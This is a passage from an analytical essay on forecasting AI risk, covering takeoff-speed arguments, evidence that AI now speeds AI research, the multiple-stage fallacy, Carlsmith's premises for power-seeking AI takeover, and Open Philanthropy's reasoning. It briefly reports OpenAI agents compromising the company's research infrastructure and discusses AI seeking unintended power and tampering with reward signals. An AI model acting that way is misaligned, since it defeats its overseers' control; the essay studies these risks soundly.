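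AI Impacts published a similar list of arguments about whether progress would jump suddenly around the time AI matched human abilities. They included the comparison between humans and chimpanzees, the possibility that intelligence depends on one key algorithm, feedback from AI improving itself, and several others. AI Impacts found none of them convincing enough to think a large jump much more likely than in other technologies, where such jumps are rare, but it called the question open.

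Going through a list this way can repeat Sinick's old mistake of discarding each argument once he had a good reply to it, when ten doubtful arguments might still add up to a serious case. Christiano considered this possibility and answered that the arguments were all as consistent with continuous acceleration as with fast takeoff, so their likelihood ratios would be close to 1, however many there were. This is the right kind of answer, but it has to hold for each argument separately, and his reply to the chimpanzee comparison seems only to weaken it.

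Christiano's slow takeoff is also very quick compared with current growth, since world output now takes well over a decade to double. If output doubled in four years and then in one, society might be unable to adjust, which would make it a fast takeoff in Ruth's sense. His essay is therefore better evidence against a sudden jump by one project than against the last step of her argument.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

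Much of this was speculation in 2018, but researchers can now measure some of it. AI can clearly do a good deal of AI research. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports on tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that models can complete by how long they take people. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), this length doubled every four months in METR's original results, and some abilities were still improving exponentially in the November update, which added much longer tasks.

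OpenAI's figures from its own research are consistent with this. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives the company's estimates of how often its agents finished research tasks without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% for tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. The October rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models.

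Ruth's first step is now well supported for tasks with checkable answers, but much less so for tasks that require judgement, such as deciding what to research. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and, according to Newsroom America, its staff found none of the results useful. OpenAI reported in September that high-level planning made up a minimal share of its agents' work, and that people still set research priorities.

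The best evidence on whether AI speeds up the next round of research is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), summarised in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, studying internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the increase. On those figures, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.8 times its earlier level.

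The estimate is uncertain. METR would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3, and its result falls to 1.4 when it includes other developers' models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the conclusion. Part of the speed-up may have come from a change in method. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, finds a clear acceleration on several measures and links it to reasoning models, which arrived in 2024 and work through a problem before answering. It warns that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are hard to check.

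A sequence thinker can put the best guess of 2 into her model and continue. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, comes close to this. He says that a naive extrapolation puts AI less than a year from fully improving itself, and that he would expect it to go badly if it happened so quickly. He also lists ways it might not happen, including wrong estimates or a bottleneck. A cluster thinker would pay more attention to how much the figure varies between analyses, and to the evidence he isn't allowed to see. But he should also notice that the result surprised some well-informed people. Mowshowitz mentions that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year.

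Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, separates two conclusions that are easy to run together. He became much more confident that AI will soon be able to do all AI research, but only moderately more confident that progress will then keep accelerating. His reasons correspond to three of Ruth's steps:

- A moderate improvement in AI had added far more research labour than he expected, so the link from better AI to faster research is much stronger than he had thought.
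- The returns on research look slightly better than he had thought, because new training methods had made progress easier.
- Anthropic roughly doubled its pace without faster growth in computing power. This rules out the view that more labour barely helps unless computing power speeds up too, but shortages could still slow research at a later stage.

He concludes that continued acceleration "could go either way". METR's own findings are a little more favourable to Ruth on computing power. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But OpenAI expects computing power to matter more as other bottlenecks disappear, and a year in which people still direct the research doesn't test what happens when AIs do all of it.

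There is less evidence about whether the gain will stay with one project. OpenAI and Anthropic both report that AI contributed heavily to their research in the same months, which is evidence against a single project suddenly leaving everyone behind, but not against a few companies doing so together. Agents that work alongside people have also improved gradually, which looks more like Christiano's picture than like an unnoticed AI taking off over a weekend.

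Society's ability to adjust is the least tested step, though events at OpenAI tested it on a small scale in the summer of 2026. After discovering in July that its agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on a model called Astra because of its possible hacking abilities. Over the following week, the computing power used for this kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59%, but other models used about 85% of the freed capacity. A developer can therefore stop particular work at short notice, but restricting one model may do little to slow research as a whole. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for AI companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules. Davidson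 thinks the last step could hold even without an explosion, because he expects full automation to make AI progress two to three times as fast in any case and says "we can't handle that".

Suppose Ruth started with 80% for every step. In light of this evidence, she might raise the first step to 99%, the second to 95%, and the steps about returns and computing power to 85% each, leaving the last two unchanged. Her total would rise from 26% to 43%. If she had instead become certain of the first two steps, where the evidence is best, and left the others at 80%, her total would have risen only to 41%.

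Tom might raise his estimate based on current measurements from 40% to 60%, which would move his average from 21% to 25%. He might also raise the weight of Ruth's argument from 1 to 2, because people have now observed part of the mechanism it describes. His average would then be 29%. He has to avoid counting the same data twice, but he has a good reason for the second change. Hanson's case for relying on the categories of growth economics was meant to hold until AI could be seen substantially improving itself, and METR's estimate is early evidence that this has begun. If AI research kept accelerating for several years while its supply of computing power grew no faster than before, Tom would have much less reason to give past growth three times the weight of Ruth's argument.

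## Does splitting an argument into steps make its conclusion look too unlikely?

Ruth reached 26% for a fast takeoff by giving each of six steps an 80% chance and multiplying. Critics of this method say it can make almost anything look unlikely, including things that later happen. They usually cite the election forecaster Nate Silver, who in August 2015 gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination, which Trump went on to win. Silver listed six stages Trump had to survive, including closer scrutiny, the early votes in Iowa and New Hampshire, and the delegate count, and gave him a 50% chance at each, which multiplies to 1.6%.

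In 2016 Yudkowsky used this forecast to explain what he called the *multiple-stage fallacy*. By then, Trump had passed four of the six stages. Silver's figures implied a 25% chance that he would pass the last two, but prediction markets, where people bet on such events, put the chance at 74%.

Yudkowsky thought Silver had probably judged the later stages by how things looked in August 2015. Silver should have imagined that Trump had already won early states, because a candidate who does that is stronger than most people had thought. Yudkowsky added that this is hard even for people who know they should do it, since imagining a surprise changes our views much less than living through one.

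He also blamed a reluctance to use extreme probabilities. The market's 74% implied something like a 90% chance that Trump would collect enough delegates and an 80% chance that he would then win at the convention. Without a market price, such figures sound overconfident, so people choose something nearer the middle. If they do this at every stage, each extra stage pushes the final probability towards zero, and someone who wants a low figure can keep adding stages. People also forget that an outcome may happen without some of the stages, although Yudkowsky didn't think this had mattered much in Silver's case.

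The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of the improbability came from the first four stages. If Silver had given the last two stages a combined probability of 74% and left the first four at 50% each, his total would have been 4.6%, which is three times as high but still low. He may have made the same mistake in the first four stages, or Trump's success may really have been unlikely. We can't tell which from one forecast.

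Sinick used the same calculation, 0.5⁶, to argue that his six arguments for quantitative degrees were unlikely to all fail. If Silver's product was too small because one hidden fact, Trump's strength, affected every stage, Sinick's may also have been too small, because his arguments had a common source. Too small a product would make him too confident in the claim they support.

### When the steps are correlated

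Suppose Ruth's six steps share a factor, such as whether intelligence is easy to improve. The factor is present half the time. When it is present, each step has a 95% chance, and when it is absent, each has a 65% chance. Any one step considered alone still has an 80% chance, but the chance that all six hold is:

(0.95⁶ + 0.65⁶) ÷ 2 ≈ 41%

The figure is higher than 26% because every step that holds makes the shared factor more likely. After five steps have held, the factor has an 87% chance of being present, and the sixth step has a 91% chance of holding. Ruth can get the right answer by multiplying if she uses the chance of each step given that the earlier ones held (80%, 83%, 85%, 88%, 90% and 91%). She goes wrong only if she uses how likely each step looks today.

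The shared factor can also be whether somebody else understands the subject better. Suppose an argument has six steps, Tom would give each step 50%, Ruth would give each step 95%, and Tom thinks he and Ruth are equally likely to be right. If he averages their figures for each step and multiplies, he gets 0.725⁶, or 15%. But if the first three steps happened, he should become 87% sure that Ruth was right and give the fourth step 89%. The correct total is the average of her total, 74%, and his, 1.6%, which is 38%. Tom can make this correction without knowing what Ruth understands better than he does.

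### Carlsmith's six premises

The best-known estimate of AI risk that splits the argument into steps is Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He asked how likely it was that, by 2070, AI systems would cause an existential catastrophe by seeking power that nobody meant them to have. An existential catastrophe is an event that drastically reduces how good humanity's future can be. Carlsmith gave each premise a probability that assumes the earlier premises are true.

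| Premise | Probability | A reason it might be false |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build highly capable AI systems that make plans and understand what power would let them do. | 65% | Progress may take longer. |
| There are strong incentives to build them. | 80% | Specialised systems that don't plan in this way may do most of the work. |
| Systems that would not seek power are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use. | 40% | Training may remove the problem, or testing may reveal it. |
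| Some systems in use seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage. | 65% | Smaller incidents may lead people to act first. |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power. | 40% | People may contain the systems, especially in a slow takeoff. |
| The loss of power is an existential catastrophe. | 95% | The systems might create a good future anyway. |

The product is about 5%. Carlsmith treated this as a lower bound, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. Carlsmith would have added a percentage point or two for such cases.

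He also warned that people using this method may not properly imagine that the earlier premises have come true, and may be reluctant to give any premise a very high probability. But he pointed out that using fewer premises, or forecasting the conclusion directly, can hide how many things have to happen. His estimate for the conclusion ranged from about 1% to 40% when he entered low and high figures for the premises, and from 1% to 10% depending on his mood.

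As a check, he rewrote the argument with three premises and gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, which also multiply to about 5%. This is only weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he had deliberately made the two sets of figures consistent.

By May 2022 Carlsmith had raised his estimate to more than 10%. Molly Hickman quotes his explanation in *How Not To Predict The Future* (2024). His earlier estimate of a 5% risk overall, with a 65% chance that the systems would exist, implied that he would be about 92% confident of safety once they did. He realised that he would not feel so confident facing a machine better than people at science, strategy and persuasion. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps had given him a lower risk than his direct judgement did, and he trusted his judgement more, though we don't yet know whether he was right to.

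### Must everything go wrong, or must everything go right?

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute thought even the higher figure was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he argued that people who try to look reasonably uncertain about each of n steps will end up with an overall probability near 1 in 2ⁿ, which is about 1.6% for six steps and 12.5% for three. He noticed that Carlsmith's 5% is close to the geometric mean of those two figures, and worried that it came largely from the number of steps.

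This could easily be a coincidence, since Carlsmith gave a reason for each figure and they range from 40% to 95%. Soares also tried the exercise. His quick estimates for the three premises gave 77%. He predicted that six premises would give a lower answer, and they gave 69%. Splitting the argument further lowered his total by 8 points, but he and Carlsmith were more than 70 points apart. Nearly all of that gap came from their beliefs about AI. For example, Soares expected powerful AI sooner and doubted that society would respond well to warnings.

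Soares's other objection was that Carlsmith had made catastrophe depend on every step going wrong, so that a single success would save us. He thought it might be more accurate to say that survival depends on several things going right. He imagined someone who believes that survival requires at least 20 years to prepare (50% likely), a fairly easy technical problem (75%) and a competent research community (60%). Multiplying these gives a 22.5% chance of survival. Soares said the numbers were only an illustration, not his own estimates.

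Someone who gives 50% to every step in a three-step argument for catastrophe and a three-step argument for survival gets 12.5% for each outcome. The two should add up to 100%, so at least one estimate must be wrong. Carlsmith had restated his argument in terms of survival, but in that version survival needed only one of his premises to fail. The result therefore had to be 95%, which is 100% minus his original 5%, so the restatement could not reveal this kind of inconsistency.

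Carlsmith replied that Soares's list works only if survival requires all three things. Humanity might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He thought some claims do require many separate things to happen, such as the claim that you will win the lottery and then be struck by lightning while a shark is eating you. A forecaster has to work out how many separate conditions a claim has. If several conditions share a cause, that cause should become a separate step. For example, someone forecasting Trump's chances could have asked directly whether he was an unusually good campaigner.

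He also doubted that most of the risk came from scenarios outside his six premises, because nearly any catastrophe of this kind would include enormous damage and a loss of human power.

I think Carlsmith is right that neither kind of list is correct by default, but the survival list makes it easier to see that risk grows with the number of companies able to build a dangerous system. Suppose ten companies can each build one, and each has an independent 95% chance of avoiding it. The chance that all ten avoid it is only about 60%. A reader who imagines one company when estimating whether "some" system will seek power may give a figure that is much too low. According to Hickman, the forecaster Eli Lifland similarly thought that a model with many ways to fail and few ways to succeed might give a much higher risk.

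Hickman's estimates show how much the choice of steps can matter. She got a 16.1% chance of catastrophe from Carlsmith's six premises, but 1.7% from a colleague's shorter list, which asks whether AI will have the motive, the means and the opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and whether the same AI or group of AIs will have all three. The shorter list gave the lower answer mainly because she put the chance of AI having the means at only 10%. She advises trying several divisions, averaging them with more weight on the ones that make most sense, and then consulting your intuition.

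### Survival stories

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI Survival Stories*, start from survival and list four ways it could happen:

- Scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- Humanity bans the research that would make it so.
- Extremely powerful AI has goals that do not lead it to destroy us.
- We can reliably detect and disable any AI that does have such goals.

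They compare these to slices of Swiss cheese, each of which blocks some accidents but has holes. Humanity is destroyed only if the danger passes through a hole in every slice. They argue that each story faces a serious difficulty. A ban, for instance, would require countries to agree even though they all stand to gain from advanced AI, and detection would have to become more reliable as AI became more powerful.

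*AI survival stories, types of risk, and the precautionary principle* (2025), a commentary on the article, describes this as reversing the usual starting point. The reader assumes that powerful AI will destroy humanity and asks what might prevent it, whereas most people assume that humanity will survive and ask for reasons to think otherwise. Cappelen and his co-authors think this puts the burden of proof on people who dismiss the risk. The reversal may help someone who has never considered why she expects to survive, but it adds no evidence.

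The structure is also similar to Carlsmith's. Any one of the four stories is enough for survival, so the chance of destruction is still a product, here of each story's chance of failing once the earlier ones have failed. If each of those chances is 50%, the risk is 6%, and if each is 90%, the risk is 66%. To get the risk below 1%, an optimist has to give each story at least a 68% chance of working even when the earlier ones have failed.

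Correlation matters even more here than it did for Ruth. Suppose the world has a 50% chance of being competent, and each story has a 10% chance of failing in a competent world and a 90% chance in an incompetent one. Each story still has a 50% chance of failing overall, but the risk of destruction is 33%, instead of the 6% it would be if the stories failed independently. Cappelen and his co-authors say that the difficulties facing the stories are structurally independent. This seems doubtful for bans and detection, since fierce competition between companies or countries would make both harder.

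Their estimates are not directly comparable with Carlsmith's, because they cover a few thousand years rather than the period up to 2070. They also count it as a failure to survive if people live on but can no longer make meaningful choices.

### The superforecasters' estimates

Open Philanthropy paid the forecasting company Good Judgment $231,000 for a review of Carlsmith's report by superforecasters, who are people with a strong measured record of prediction. In September 2022, 21 of them, including ten AI experts, worked separately and gave a probability for each premise and for the whole argument. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where other superforecasters joined in, and everyone had a chance to revise their answers in May 2023. This table gives the median answers:

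| Question | Carlsmith, 2021 | Superforecasters, September 2022 | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems possible | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Strong incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe systems much harder to build | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| More than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Humanity loses power | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| Product of the six figures | 5% | 0.9% | 0.2% |
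| Stated chance of the whole | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters' estimates seem to show the multiple-stage fallacy in May 2023 but not in September 2022. In May 2023, their stated 1% was about five times the product of their medians, so the product seemed to understate what they really believed. In September 2022, the product was three times higher than the stated figure.

The comparison can go either way, even when nobody has made a mistake, because the product of several medians need not equal the median of people's own products. Suppose three people judge two steps. One says 90% and 10%, another says 10% and 90%, and the last says 50% and 50%. The median for each step is 50%, so the product of the medians is 25%. But the three people's own products are 9%, 9% and 25%, with a median of 9%.

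Most of the stated figures were also not separate judgements. For more than half of the 21 original reviewers, the overall answer is the product of their six answers, allowing for rounding. Two gave much higher overall answers than their premises implied. One said 15% when the six probabilities multiply to 0.4%, and the other said 5% when they multiply to less than 0.01%. These two may have had other routes to catastrophe in mind or interpreted a premise differently.

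Good Judgment asked the reviewers whether the product of their probabilities for the premises differed from the probability they would have given the conclusion directly. But someone who has just worked through six premises can no longer give a direct estimate uninfluenced by them. A proper test would randomly assign some forecasters to estimate the whole question and others to estimate the steps, using questions whose answers later become known.

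Six answers of 50% would have given 1.6%, eight times the product of the superforecasters' final medians, so a preference for middling probabilities doesn't explain their low total either. They gave higher probabilities than Carlsmith to the first three premises and far lower ones to the rest. They doubted that harmful power-seeking would cause so much damage, and especially that it would disempower humanity. The last premise depends partly on values, because people who agree that AI would take over can still disagree about how bad the result would be.

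On a differently worded question, the same group gave a 6% chance that humanity would go extinct, or have its future potential drastically curtailed, by 2200 because people had lost control of artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI is roughly AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and the question assumed that it existed by 2070. The group gave that assumption only a 40% chance, which reduces the 6% to 2.4% and narrows the gap with the 1%. The question also allowed 130 more years and did not require all of Carlsmith's premises. These differences could account for the rest of the gap, so the gap doesn't show that splitting the argument lowered the estimate.

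An earlier group of reviewers, chosen for their knowledge of the subject, disagreed far more. Using the same six premises, the philosopher David Thorstad put the risk at 0.00002% and Kokotajlo put it at 65%, more than three million times as high, so people can use this method and still reach very different answers. Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to only 44%, and he was among the reviewers who worried about the multiple-stage fallacy.

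### Longer and more recent chains

Ari Allyn-Feuer and Ted Sanders (2023) went further in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. They listed ten conditions for AI to be able to do nearly all valuable work, at roughly human cost or less, by 2043. They estimated the probability of each condition assuming the earlier ones were met.

| Condition | Probability |
|---|---|
| People invent the necessary algorithms. | 60% |
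| The AI can learn faster than humans do. | 40% |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one person. | 16% |
| People invent cheap, good robots and make enough of them. | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows enormously. | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress. | 70% |
| Delays caused by AI itself do not derail it. | 90% |
| Wars do not derail it. | 70% |
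| Pandemics do not derail it. | 90% |
| Severe economic depressions do not derail it. | 95% |

These probabilities multiply to 0.4%. One objection is that meeting some of the conditions makes others more likely. If companies had AI that could quickly learn almost any job, they would have strong reasons to build more chips and power stations, and they could use the AI to make itself cheaper and design better robots. If we therefore raise the probability of low enough running costs to 50%, and the probabilities for robots and chips to 80% each, the total becomes 2.9%, about seven times as high. Conditioning more carefully on the early steps would thus make a large difference, but someone who expects such AI by 2043 must also disagree with many of the other figures.

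The last five conditions raise a different problem, because a war or pandemic could delay AI by several years without stopping it from arriving by 2043. A forecaster therefore has to consider how long each delay would last and how early AI would otherwise have arrived. The estimate is also more than three years old, and AI now does a good deal of AI research, so anyone repeating it would have to reconsider at least the first two conditions.

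One critic on LessWrong replied with a multi-step argument, perhaps as a joke. The critic supposed that even a very good forecaster has a 90% chance of not underestimating the probability of the first step, then 80%, 70%, 60%, 55% and 50% for the next five, because each is harder to judge. The forecaster would then have only an 8% chance of not underestimating any of the six. But the critic made up these figures and ignored the possibility that overestimates at some steps cancel out underestimates at others.

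The dispute returned in 2025, when Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like current methods would kill everyone. In *Against “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog (2025) replied by splitting the argument into five steps. He gave a 90% chance that people build such AI, a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to align it with human aims, and a 30% chance that more sophisticated methods then fail too. He gave a 40% chance that people do not shut it down after a near miss, and an 80% chance that it is able to kill or disempower everyone. Multiplying these gives a 2.6% chance that all five steps hold.

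The middle steps are the hardest to condition on. If ordinary training has failed, the problem is harder than he expected, which makes the more sophisticated methods less likely to work. If those fail too, developers may have trouble even recognising a near miss. Raising the last three figures to 60%, 60% and 90% gives a total of 9%. How much to raise them depends on how the earlier failures happened. We have some reason to think developers will prevent the problem that matters most if they have repeatedly prevented others in advance, but little reason if they noticed and repaired each one only after it appeared.

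### The case for multiplying

The multiplication itself is exact. For any three events:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B)

This is called the *chain rule*, and it holds however strongly the events depend on one another. If the result is wrong, either at least one of the probabilities is wrong or the outcome does not require all of A, B and C.

Jeff Kaufman gave roughly this reply when Yudkowsky called his estimate of the chance of reviving a cryonically frozen person a ridiculous example of the fallacy. Kaufman said his probabilities assumed success at the earlier steps, and that he had considered other routes and found them much less likely. He had also wanted cryonics to work. Two friends had almost convinced him that it would, and he became more sceptical only when he tried to put numbers on the steps. He asked for more examples of the method going wrong before anyone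 called it a fallacy.

A commenter defended part of Yudkowsky's criticism. Kaufman had given only about a 3% chance that a person would be frozen and kept frozen successfully. If this did happen, it might be because cryonics had become popular and well funded, which would also make it more likely that somebody developed a way to revive people. Kaufman had estimated about 30 probabilities, and it would be very hard to adjust them all for possibilities like this one.

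Other commenters disliked the name "fallacy" because it lets people dismiss an estimate just for having several steps, without finding a mistake in it. One quoted a participant in a forecasting tournament who recalled that its top forecasters used the method all the time. Their success is some evidence for it, although they mostly forecast events a few months or years away.

People can also make the opposite mistake and count too many routes to an outcome. In September 2022 Hickman had to forecast whether Xi Jinping would still be general secretary of the Chinese Communist Party at the end of the year. She listed ways he might not be, such as dying, retiring, losing a power struggle or taking a different title, and she could easily think of more. She gave each a small probability, combined them as if they were independent, and concluded that he had a 72% chance of staying. The average forecaster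 on the platform said 94%, and he did stay.

Thirty-three routes at 1% each would produce a figure like hers. But a 1% chance is hard to tell from a 0.1% chance, and at 0.1% each, he would have a 97% chance of staying. A long list of ways AI could cause a catastrophe can mislead people in the same way, especially if nobody writes down the probabilities and people judge by the length of the list.

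The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) described an experiment by Maya Bar-Hillel that helps to explain both mistakes. People chose between bets on drawing coloured marbles from a bag. They preferred a bet with a 48% chance of winning, on drawing red seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red, to a simple bet with a 50% chance. But they preferred the simple bet to one with a 52% chance, on drawing red at least once in seven tries from a bag that was 10% red. They had overestimated the chance that all seven draws would be red and underestimated the chance that at least one would be.

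Vivid details can make people overestimate how likely a series of events is. In 1982 Tversky and Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked a separate group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in relations. The second group's answer was about three times as high, even though a break that follows an invasion can't be more likely than a break with or without an invasion. A detailed story about AI taking over may seem plausible for the same reason, and putting a probability on each step is a good way to resist this effect.

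But splitting an outcome into alternatives tends to make it look more likely. Tversky and Derek Koehler (1994) asked Stanford students about the causes of death in the United States. Students who considered natural causes as a whole estimated that they accounted for 58% of deaths, while those who gave separate estimates for heart disease, cancer and other natural causes reached a total of 73%. Experts do this too. In a 1995 study by Donald Redelmeier, Koehler, Varda Liberman and Tversky, 52 doctors each estimated the probability of one of four possible outcomes for the same patient. Exactly one of the four had to happen, but the average estimates added up to 164%.

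On this evidence, a list of survival stories may make survival look more likely than it is, the opposite of what Cappelen and his co-authors wanted. A list of ways AI could kill everyone may do the same for extinction. None of these experiments tested chains of conditional probabilities about an unprecedented technology, so they cannot show whether Carlsmith's 5% was too low. But they suggest a simple check, in which one group estimates the chance of catastrophe and another the chance of survival, each person using whatever steps seem natural, to see how far the two average answers are from adding up to 100%.

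## How did Open Philanthropy apply cluster thinking to AI risk?

Karnofsky soon had to use cluster thinking on AI risk himself. Two months after his essay appeared, Karnofsky (2014) announced in *Open Philanthropy Project (formerly GiveWell Labs)* that the branch of GiveWell open to causes of any kind was now called the Open Philanthropy Project. It became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and was renamed Coefficient Giving on 18 November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025). In *Biological Anchors* (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander guessed that the organization held most of the money in AI safety, so its way of weighing arguments affected the whole field.

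### The 2012 critique

In 2012 Karnofsky explained on LessWrong why GiveWell would not recommend the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute argued that within 20 to 100 years somebody might build an AI vastly smarter than people, that the AI would reshape the world to suit its goal, and that almost any goal would be disastrous unless people designed it very carefully. It therefore wanted to work out in advance how to give an AI a "Friendly" goal.

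Karnofsky objected that this scenario was "far more specific and conjunctive than it appears at first glance". He argued that the institute's theory would be useful only if AI jumped suddenly to general intelligence. If specialised programs improved gradually instead, they might change the world so much that the theory no longer applied. The theory also required an AI's goal to be separable from its intelligence, but he thought programmers tended to judge whether a program such as Siri was intelligent by whether it was helpful. He compared some of the institute's work to designing Facebook before the internet was in use. He saw an over 90% chance that the institute's distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant, unimportant or nonsensical.

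He did not reach this figure by multiplying the probabilities of separate steps, and it concerned the value of the institute's theory more than the danger of AI. He thought disaster was more than 90% likely if the institute switched on an all-powerful AI after 100 of the world's ablest people had checked its goal, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. He preferred "tool" AI, which would work like Google Maps, calculating the best route and displaying it without acting on it.

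The critique also covered matters unrelated to the argument about AI. The institute had few impressive endorsements or achievements, and in 2009, when its budget was $541,000, it had lost about $119,000 to theft. The theft was a reason to doubt that the institute would use a donation well. Karnofsky was thus weighing several perspectives two years before he named the method. He also rejected the argument that the stakes justified a donation even if the chance of success was tiny.

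### What had changed by 2016

Karnofsky explained why he changed his mind in Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016). His most important reason was that he had come to interpret experts' silence differently. In 2012 he had assumed that AI researchers had strong counterarguments and weren't bothering to state them. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people in the field and gathered that their colleagues mostly had no interest in the subject, or feared looking unserious, but had no specific reasons to dismiss it.

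The philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* then made much the same arguments as the institute. Karnofsky expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it, but Stuart Russell, a prominent AI researcher, agreed that there was a problem. The criticisms Karnofsky read seemed weak, and none of them used his own argument about tools. A conference in early 2015 convinced him that the hidden counterarguments did not exist.

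Suppose experts would stay silent 90% of the time if the institute's arguments were bad and 30% of the time if they were good. Their silence would then be evidence against the arguments, with a likelihood ratio of 3 to 1. But if most researchers have never considered the question, they might stay silent 90% of the time either way, and their silence would not be evidence. Karnofsky was wrong about what would lead experts to give an opinion, not about consulting them. He learned this when a prediction he had made failed.

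Other considerations supported the same conclusion. Progress in reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding it for what it does, suggested that agents might be easier to build than tools. The institute had become better run. Karnofsky had also grown more willing to take seriously a simple, logical argument with strange implications but no clear flaws. He found that the philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who reasoned this way, had supported equal rights for women and the decriminalisation of homosexuality long before most people did. He had expected many of Bentham's conclusions to look foolish today.

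This last change moved Karnofsky towards sequence thinking. The evidence for it is weak, because people remember Bentham partly for having been right, and thinkers whose simple arguments led them to wrong conclusions are easier to forget. Karnofsky still thought it unwise to act on an argument merely because it seemed logical, and wanted people to investigate it thoroughly first.

### "At least 10%"

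In *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky (May 2016) defined *transformative AI* as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. He gave it at least a 10% chance of arriving within 20 years "with moderate robustness", and at least a 1% chance "with high robustness". He meant that he was fairly confident that the most thorough possible investigation would put the chance at 10% or more, and highly confident that it would put it at 1% or more. He was applying the sense of robustness from his 2014 essay to a probability.

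He drew on three kinds of evidence:

- **Surveys.** In the survey he thought most useful, AI researchers gave the year by which they saw a 10% chance of machines that could do most human professions. The median answer was 2024 and the mean was 2034. He suspected that most of them had answered off the cuff.
- **Trends.** Affordable computers had perhaps already matched the processing power of a human brain, or had a reasonable chance of doing so within 20 years. He thought this said little about what AI would be able to do.
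- **Technical advisers.** Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, Chris Olah, Jacob Steinhardt and three other researchers listed the main problems that AI had yet to solve. The list was not clearly long, and many of the problems might have overlapping solutions. Taken together, the researchers' views pointed to a chance of 10% or more.

Karnofsky gave the advisers by far the most weight, although Amodei, Olah and Steinhardt were close friends of his and readers could not check what they had told him. The sources were also not fully independent, since anyone impressed by recent progress in deep learning would probably have given a high estimate in both a survey and a private conversation.

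But he could say what would have lowered his estimate, such as a longer and more varied list of unsolved problems. He also gave low probabilities elsewhere, including at most a 5% chance that meat grown from stem cells would compete with ordinary meat within 20 years. This makes it less likely that he chose 10% only because he was reluctant to go lower, a reluctance he criticized in people who say "one in a million".

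The same month, he explained the decision to make AI risk a major priority in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. He judged the cause by its importance, how neglected it was, and whether useful work was possible. He had been most doubtful about the last, but became less so after learning about technical problems that people could already study, such as how to stop an AI from tampering with its reward signal. He also thought that supporting a new field could be worthwhile even if its early research was not.

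Staff asked to talk with 35 AI researchers, especially sceptics, and spoke with 25. They met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected. But a few well-known researchers who might have been very sceptical declined to talk, and most of the 25 had not thought much about the risks. Open Philanthropy (2016) also recorded a conversation with Hanson about whether a few insights could give one AI a decisive lead within days or weeks. Karnofsky listed the danger of an "echo chamber" among his reservations.

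Karnofsky's reasoning resembled cluster thinking in that he consulted several perspectives and refused to rely on a tiny probability of an enormous effect. But he also argued, as a sequence thinker would, that the stakes were high enough to more than make up for a probability of only 10%. His 2014 essay allows this when an argument is moderately robust. Its exception for promising new ideas may also apply, since in 2016 he was mainly committing a year of senior staff time, after which he would review the decision.

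### The biological anchors

Open Philanthropy next commissioned detailed reports that each followed one line of reasoning much further. In the best known, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, Open Philanthropy researcher Ajeya Cotra (2020) asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI with 2020 methods, and when somebody could afford it. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the human brain as proof that some amount of computation is enough. There are several ways to count the computation that "trained" the brain, so she used six, which she called anchors.

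Three of them assume a neural network somewhat more powerful than a brain, and use this formula:

training computation = F × H × K × Pᵅ

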